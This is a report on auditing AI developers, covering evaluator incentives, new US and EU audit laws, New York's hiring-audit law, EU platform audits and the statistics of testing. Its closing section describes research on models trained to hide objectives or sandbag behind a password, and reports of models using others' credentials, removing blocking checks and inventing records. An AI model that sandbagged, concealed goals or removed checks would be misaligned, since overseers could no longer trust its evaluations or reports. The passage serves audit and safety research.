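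Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Their result seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings, though it bears less directly on how well the ratings predicted default. Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied agencies that began rating structured finance (securities assembled from many loans) when the established agencies had extremely poor reputations. The newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies did. Flynn and Ghent also found suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share.

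Competition can also improve evaluations. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* examines the ratings of insurance companies, where a new agency designed its scale for insurers that were better than average for their existing grade. Those insurers had a reason to pay for a second rating that set them apart. A developer that was safer than its rivals might likewise seek a demanding evaluator, if its customers knew which evaluators were demanding. Becker and Milbourn also mention research showing that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and soon learn whether they were right.

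AI evaluation currently looks more like credit rating than stock analysis, since the company being judged often pays the evaluator and the worst errors may take years to appear. AI companies can also shop for evaluators in a way that the bond issuers Becker and Milbourn studied could not. Moody's could rate a company from its public accounts without permission, but nobody can examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Structured finance is a closer comparison, because sellers of the securities can avoid a rating by withholding information.

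A rating agency also has thousands of clients and can easily absorb the loss of one, whereas an evaluator with three clients could lose a third of its income over one unwelcome report. The main reason for hope is that some evaluators, including METR, don't take fees from AI companies and so have less to gain from pleasing them.

### Should governments do the inspecting?

Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would make a government's job easier, because it could watch five or ten of them instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. That would reduce the government's work if the companies are, say, employers who use AI to screen job applicants, but not if they are five developers of the most advanced models. Hadfield and Clark also doubt that two or three companies could sustain a competitive market, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. By that standard,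 five developers might support two private regulators, which is too few for much competition.

A government could send its own inspectors instead. Companies could not replace them with more lenient ones, and the public would know whom to blame for a failure. The government would need much of the same expertise anyway to grade private regulators. Bova and colleagues tested this approach in their model, using a government inspector as good at catching violations as a thorough auditor. The inspector deterred unsafe behaviour wherever society would want companies to be safe, and did so more completely than private auditors with vigilant pay.

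Bova and colleagues still prefer private auditors, because the inspector in their model also slowed companies down when the risks were low and society would have gained from speed. Private auditors did this much less, since they stopped investing in thorough checks once these were no longer profitable. But Bova and colleagues say overregulation stops being an important concern when the harm AI companies could do to everyone else is large enough. People who fear a catastrophe should therefore find this argument for private auditors less persuasive than people who mainly fear delay.

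The stronger objections to government inspectors are practical. Fathom maintains that direct regulation cannot keep up with the technology and could stifle it, and cites the EU's AI Act as a warning. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough of the best engineers, or that public employees would have the incentives to invent new inspection methods. The British and American government institutes have already found faults in unreleased models, so public testing is at least possible. But Gujarat turned to private auditors because its own inspections had worked poorly, and the US aviation regulator also failed in its supervision of Boeing. Government inspectors without enough money or political support would be no better than lax private auditors.

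A government could also combine the two by following the Gujarat experiment more closely. It would keep a list of approved private evaluators, assign them to developers itself, and employ a small team to repeat some of their work and plant faults. Evaluators would compete for a place on the list rather than for the approval of the companies they examine. This seems to suit the handful of companies building the most advanced models better than Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would. Their scheme has a stronger case where thousands of businesses use AI for similar tasks and harms are frequent enough to count.

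## What do laws and official agreements require?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an audit every year, but the developers will choose the auditor. California will regulate people who audit AI, but its two new laws do not require anyone to hire them. None of the new American laws lets the government assign auditors to AI developers, the way the Gujarat experiment assigned them to factories. Some narrower laws, such as New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's rules for the largest online platforms, already require independent audits. The table shows where the newer measures stood in early December 2026.

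| Measure | Status | Who must have an audit? | By whom, against what? | Maximum penalty | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Law, audits not yet required | Large frontier developers | Independent third party; the Act's rules on safety frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law, not yet applied | Nobody | Registered auditors; industry standards, where they exist | Removal from the register | 1 January 2029 |
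| California SB 813 | Law, not yet applied | Nobody | State-designated IVOs; methods they propose themselves | Loss of designation | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Six companies | External auditor; standards for internal controls still to come | None | 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | "Very large" frontier developers | Federally licensed IVO; adequacy of the safety framework | $1 million per violation per day | None yet |
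| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, applied in stages | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | Notified body; the Act's technical requirements | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 and 2027 in the original text |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code, linked to duties in force | Signatories with the most powerful models | External evaluators; the code's rules on testing | None for breaking the code itself | August 2025 |

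### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide for developers by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training of the same model, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer that found a much more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

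Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Illinois defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Auditors therefore don't have to look for discrimination or for chatbots that encourage self-harm.

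The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework. The law lists ten topics it must cover, such as cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models, but does not say how safe a model has to be. A company that promises not to release any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon could pass the audit, and so could one that promises only that senior staff will discuss the test results. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish such frameworks, so this problem is likely to arise elsewhere.

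The law requires developers to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. But developers can insist that the auditor read the material on their premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. A developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, and the law doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client.

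The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general can request the report, but the company may make the same redactions in that copy. State officials may therefore know little more than the public about a finding the company regards as a trade secret.

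The maximum fine for a first violation is no more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer could conceivably save money by skipping its first one. It would then face a lot of bad publicity and a fine of up to $3 million for its next violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

### California

California's legislature had tried several times to require AI audits but had not enacted a requirement by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee reported that an early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier models required a yearly audit, as did drafts of bills on health care and companion chatbots, but the requirement was dropped from each. Two bills that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots were before the legislature at the time. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of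 rules on who could carry out audits and what standards they should apply.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. For example, California requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and an audit of that procedure would probably count. A test of whether a model can help design a virus might not, unless a company commissioned it as part of complying with a state law.

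Registering is mostly paperwork. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, the laws it audits against, a description of its services and its standard procedure, and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law does not require an exam. It does regulate how registered auditors behave:

- They cannot audit their own work, or a client in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. An ordinary fee does not count as such an interest.
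- They cannot assign somebody who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors cannot seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from accepting one for a year afterwards.
- Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had.

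If auditors follow the last rule, a reader can distinguish an audit based on a few weeks of questions from one in which the auditor examined the weights. However, the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the violation, and can refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the independence and reporting requirements, and their own state board investigates complaints against them. These provisions will make it easier for accountancy firms to enter the market than for small companies of AI specialists.

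The other law, SB 813, creates a more select group of auditors, the independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible". The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply, what criteria they have to meet and when it can suspend them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. They can accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, provided it does not depend on the outcome.

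IVOs will report every year on their methods and on any changes to their governance or funding that affect their independence. They do not have to tell the state what they found at any company or how often their verdicts turned out to be wrong. The agency would need that sort of information to grade them, so its ability to do so depends largely on whether it asks for more when it writes the criteria.

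The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. By June 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission, and the agency will set criteria for auditors rather than safety standards for AI systems. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but their employers may later be assessed under the criteria they help write.

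### Was the register premature?

The Chamber of Commerce also opposed the register of auditors. At a hearing in July 2025, its representative Laura Bennett called AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). Bennett warned that a register without standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and to distrust. The law adds to this concern by requiring auditors to display their registration number on all advertisements for covered audits. Customers could easily take the number as a sign of quality, although the state has only collected the auditor's description of itself. The agency will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see only the advertisement will miss it.

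The bill's supporters answered that it made auditors accountable for work they were already selling and did not force anybody to have an audit. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called it a good first step. In 2026 the legislators who introduced the two bills answered more fully by pairing them, so that SB 813 would supply the standards and AB 1405 the register. The legislature also moved the register's start from 2027 to 2029.

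This answer is weaker now that SB 813 no longer includes the commission. The bill still sets criteria for IVOs, but ordinary registered auditors don't have to meet them. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If there are still no such standards for some kinds of system in 2029, the Chamber's objection will apply in full to audits of those systems.

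Waiting would also have had drawbacks. Clients already struggle to identify competent auditors, and without a register they have nowhere to report a bad one. The published procedures may also help standards develop, because auditors and researchers will be able to compare them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined set of expectations, but still considered the two laws a small step in the right direction, towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also welcomed the laws, though it would prefer federal requirements.

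Other states have been more tentative. Connecticut has opted for a pilot and Virginia for a study.

### The White House Accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

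In early December the White House set deadlines. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor hired by the deadline may therefore have to agree on the scope of its work before it knows what controls the company should have.

A company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment, and perhaps stricter regulation later, but not a fine. It could also meet the deadline with a narrow audit. For example, the four embedded assessments that OpenAI has linked to the Accord do not check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants audits made compulsory for all frontier developers, told Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. That is an argument for setting a minimum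 scope for audits soon, whether in the Accord or in law.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would make audits by private firms a federal requirement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The government would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and each "very large" frontier developer would need one. Daniel King, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation and supports the bill, explains that the IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This would close the main gap in the Illinois law, since a weak framework could fail the assessment. Auditors would also have a much more demanding job, because they would have to decide how much risk is acceptable without detailed technical standards in the law.

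A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Under an earlier draft, released in June, the IVO would have checked the developer twice a year, with access to the developer's staff and unredacted records. The federal body that licensed IVOs could have referred problems they found to the US attorney general.

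The bill could also weaken existing law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's first compulsory audit might then never take place. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones. Illinois lets developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules require audits that are at least as strict.

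Some rival bills rely on the government rather than private auditors. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the review was late. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is strong where testing requires classified knowledge of weapons, but weaker for a company's internal controls, which the NSA review would not cover.

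In the Senate, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also favoured placing independent monitors inside AI companies, under a law that would cover every company and not just volunteers. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill that would set a federal minimum for testing, auditing and disclosure.

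None of these bills has passed either chamber, and any not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring forecasts in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Developers can't safely assume that Congress will replace the Illinois rules before 2028.

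### Europe and the UK

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. The assessment covers matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Often the company that makes the system does the assessment itself, without a third-party auditor, as with software for screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers.

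Outside examination is required mainly for biometric systems and for products that already need it. The maker of a facial recognition system must have it examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work, unless the maker has fully applied official European standards. If a medical device needs a notified body's approval under existing law, the same body also examines its AI. In both cases the maker normally chooses and pays the notified body.

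Notified bodies can get unusually deep access. They can examine the data used to train and test a system and, if other reasonable methods have proved insufficient, demand access to the model itself, including its weights. The Act also requires a new assessment if a system is substantially modified after an audit, but a system that keeps learning does not need one for changes that its maker planned and documented at the start.

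Under the original text, these rules would apply to systems such as hiring software from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The EU's problem is much like California's, except that the EU had already set a date for companies to comply.

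Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must test them for serious risks, but the Act does not require outside testers. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply, and those that sign are expected to use independent external evaluators in addition to running their own tests.

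Signatories do not need external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and cannot find anyone suitably qualified. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators. A developer that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but it makes that decision itself. Developers also choose their own external evaluators.

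The UK has no general law requiring AI audits. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI, and some have powers that could serve a similar purpose. The data protection regulator, for instance, can order an audit of how an organisation handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. The government's plans for AI auditors, including the code of ethics that the BCS consortium is writing, are voluntary. Most British companies will therefore buy an AI audit only if a customer, insurer or investor asks for one.

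## What happened where AI audits became compulsory?

Illinois will require its first safety audits in 2028, but companies have already undergone compulsory audits under two narrower laws. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend posts, videos and products. Under both laws, the company hires and pays its own auditor.

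### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that plays a large part in choosing people for jobs or promotions. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such software has had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors also calculate the ratio for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the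 software without breaking that law.

The ratio is a limited measure even when the auditor calculates it correctly. In a sample this small, a gap of ten percentage points would appear by chance about one time in six if the software treated men and women alike. A good ratio doesn't show that the software finds people who can do the job, since choosing applicants by lottery would also produce a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. The ratio also doesn't compare men and women with the same qualifications. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so software that rejected every applicant with a speech impairment could still get a perfect result.

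When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women did, so the ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 140 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If 20 more people of unknown sex had applied in the first example, the true selection rate for women could have been anywhere from 24% (if all 20 were women whom the software rejected) to 44% (if all were women whom it selected), and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits,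 they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. Assuming instead that these people resemble the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

Employers with too little data can use other employers' data or artificial test data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, so the resulting ratios probably don't measure anything about the software.

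Auditors also applied the formula differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the definition divides by the highest rate. Auditors had evidently made different choices about which groups could serve as the benchmark. The city left them even more freedom in other parts of the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor should get access to the software, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

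### Why a missing audit may be legal

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they looked at 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers about anything the students might have missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for employers such as shops and warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that went only to applicants.

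The other 373 employers in the study may not have broken the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may use it in a way that the law does not cover. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% could reasonably decide that it doesn't need an audit, while a competitor that uses the same software with the weights reversed needs one.

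Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and they don't have to report that decision. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not apply. But an employer with no posted audit may be unaware of the law or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

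Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of software that the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

The law gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Even so, just over half of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted.

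Even employers that published one audit did not always publish another. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and the city does not keep a public archive, which makes it difficult to follow a tool's results over time.

### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants often can't tell whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score, which makes it hard for them to complain.

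In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

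The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditors' independence and methods. The department had chosen the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits, so its check could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their software. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints,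 or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

The department has become more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. In October the department proposed a rule that companies cannot escape liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming their technology. It has also shown it will pursue large companies, reaching a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

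WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces but gives no example of an employer penalised under it. More investigators could find more missing audits, but the rule would still let an employer avoid an audit by giving the software slightly less weight in its decisions.

### Europe's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include explaining how its recommender systems work and offering users a version that does not rely on profiling them.

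The European Commission designates each platform by name, so platforms have little say over whether the law applies to them, and a missing audit is easy to spot. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, 2026) names Temu and XNXX.com as the two platforms whose reports had not appeared when the second round came out in late 2025.

*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that a key part of each audit is analysing the platform's own assessment of the risks it creates, such as the spread of illegal content. The audit reports are much more detailed than New York's tables of ratios. For example, X's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) has 86 pages and describes the auditor's tests, their dates and the findings.

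In the first round, 18 of 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, with Wikipedia the only exception. In the second, 19 of 23 did. One failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) breaks the opinions down into individual conclusions, and the share that were negative fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. A platform with 30 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would still get a negative overall opinion about 84% of the time. The overall opinion therefore barely distinguishes a platform that failed on one minor point from one that neglected many serious duties.

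The fall from 11% to 6% is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that platforms behaved better. Four of the platforms in the second round were new, and a change in how strict the auditors were would also affect the figures. KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it isn't a disinterested judge of how well the system works.

At least one platform also changed its auditor after an unfavourable report. FTI Consulting had been more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, and gave unfavourable opinions on matters that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) criticises X for hiring a new auditor, BDO, rather than working on FTI's recommendations. BDO may have been just as strict, but other audit firms will have noticed that the most critical auditor lost its client.

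### Criteria that the platforms wrote

The Act's most ambitious provisions, Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, but do not specify how much reduction is enough. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess these risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. The platforms themselves supplied some of the benchmarks for compliance.

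Letting a platform define compliance for itself makes an audit much easier to pass. The platform might define it as having a written procedure for reviewing its recommender system. The auditor could then confirm that the procedure exists and that staff followed it, without testing whether the system steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm.

The second round was still uneven. KPMG found that reports on systemic risk ranged from very short to very long, and that some platforms had not assessed how likely or severe the risks were. Content moderation drew the most negative opinions. Platforms also still had trouble with their terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content and transparency reports. Auditors can check most of these duties against fairly clear requirements, but nobody has defined an acceptable level of risk to an election.

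Auditors sometimes gave no opinion. KPMG counted two platforms that received no overall opinion in the second round. Auditors also withheld opinions on particular obligations at every platform the Commission was formally investigating. They may not have wanted to contradict the regulator before it finished its work, but as a result the public learned least from the audits about the regulator's main concerns. FTI's work on X shows that an auditor could give an opinion during an investigation.

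Despite these faults, Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* judged the audits more useful on average than the platforms' own risk assessments, because they went through the law article by article. Platforms then had to explain how they would respond to the criticisms. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the Commission and national regulators spent the following year studying the audits and risk assessments to find the risks that came up most often. DSA Observatory nevertheless questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits in enforcement. New York's law does not require employers to respond to a bad result.

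### Would audits of AI developers go the same way?

The leading AI developers will probably find it harder than New York's employers to claim that an audit law does not cover them. Illinois's thresholds for computing power and revenue apply to a few well-known companies, whose position is much like that of Europe's platforms.

Europe's problem with criteria is more likely to recur. Auditors in Illinois will check developers against safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would ask auditors to judge whether a framework is good enough. European auditors struggled with "systemic risk" in two rounds of audits, so auditors probably won't be able to judge confidently what risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

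More precise criteria would help only if they measured the right thing. New York's formula is far more exact than anything in Articles 34 and 35, but a useless or harmful tool can still get a perfect ratio. A law that graded developers on, say, the percentage of dangerous requests their chatbots refuse could have the same weakness, because the figure would not cover agents or models that the company uses only internally.

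In New York, publishing an audit could also be riskier for an employer than breaking the law. The same may be true for developers in Illinois, where the maximum fine for a first violation is small for a company large enough to need an audit. A missing report would embarrass developers more than the average employer because they are more conspicuous, but a developer that expected publication to lead to a damaging lawsuit might still prefer the fine.

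Neither record can show whether compulsory audits make AI safer. New York has no reliable figures on discrimination before and after the law, and the EU required audits of every designated platform, so there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. The auditors also did not have to look for dangerous abilities that a model might conceal, or work out whether it behaved differently because it had detected a test. Many of New York's auditors could not have examined the software closely, because their clients rented it from vendors and had no access to its inner workings or training data. AI developers own their models and could give auditors access to both.

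## Can an audit find faults that ordinary tests miss?

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those users send, and finds no failures. A chatbot that fails on average once in every 1,000 requests would pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the chatbot fails no more than once a day on average, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

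The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor might write 30 scenarios and produce 100 versions of each. If the chatbot tends to pass or fail all the versions of a scenario together, the auditor has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to almost 10%.

Users' prompts also differ from a random sample of test questions. Some users look for wording that gets past the safeguards and then share it, so a failure too rare to appear in any test can happen thousands of times in a day. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. For example, a model might respond properly at first and then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed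 the context.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in everyday use, so the company also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. The agents change the task, see how the model responds and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A search like this can find faults that a fixed set of tests misses, but it can't show how many remain, because nobody knows how many there were to begin with.

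### Finding planted faults

Researchers can get round this problem by planting a fault in a model and giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. A government could grade evaluators in much the same way. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only query the model did not. Deeper access probably helped, but with so few teams we can't tell whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

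The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set its auditors a harder problem, because they also had to recognise models with nothing wrong with them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, so one that sandbagged in a test of hacking skills would look less dangerous than it was. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team was allowed to give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

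A second team, of three or four people, had 160 working hours to decide which of five models were sandbagging, without training them. They got one right. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right.

Most of the auditors' mistakes came from relying on black-box methods. The first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their deliberate errors looked unintentional. The auditors also used probes, which are simple formulas that check a model's activations for a pattern associated with deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to odd habits such as double negatives.

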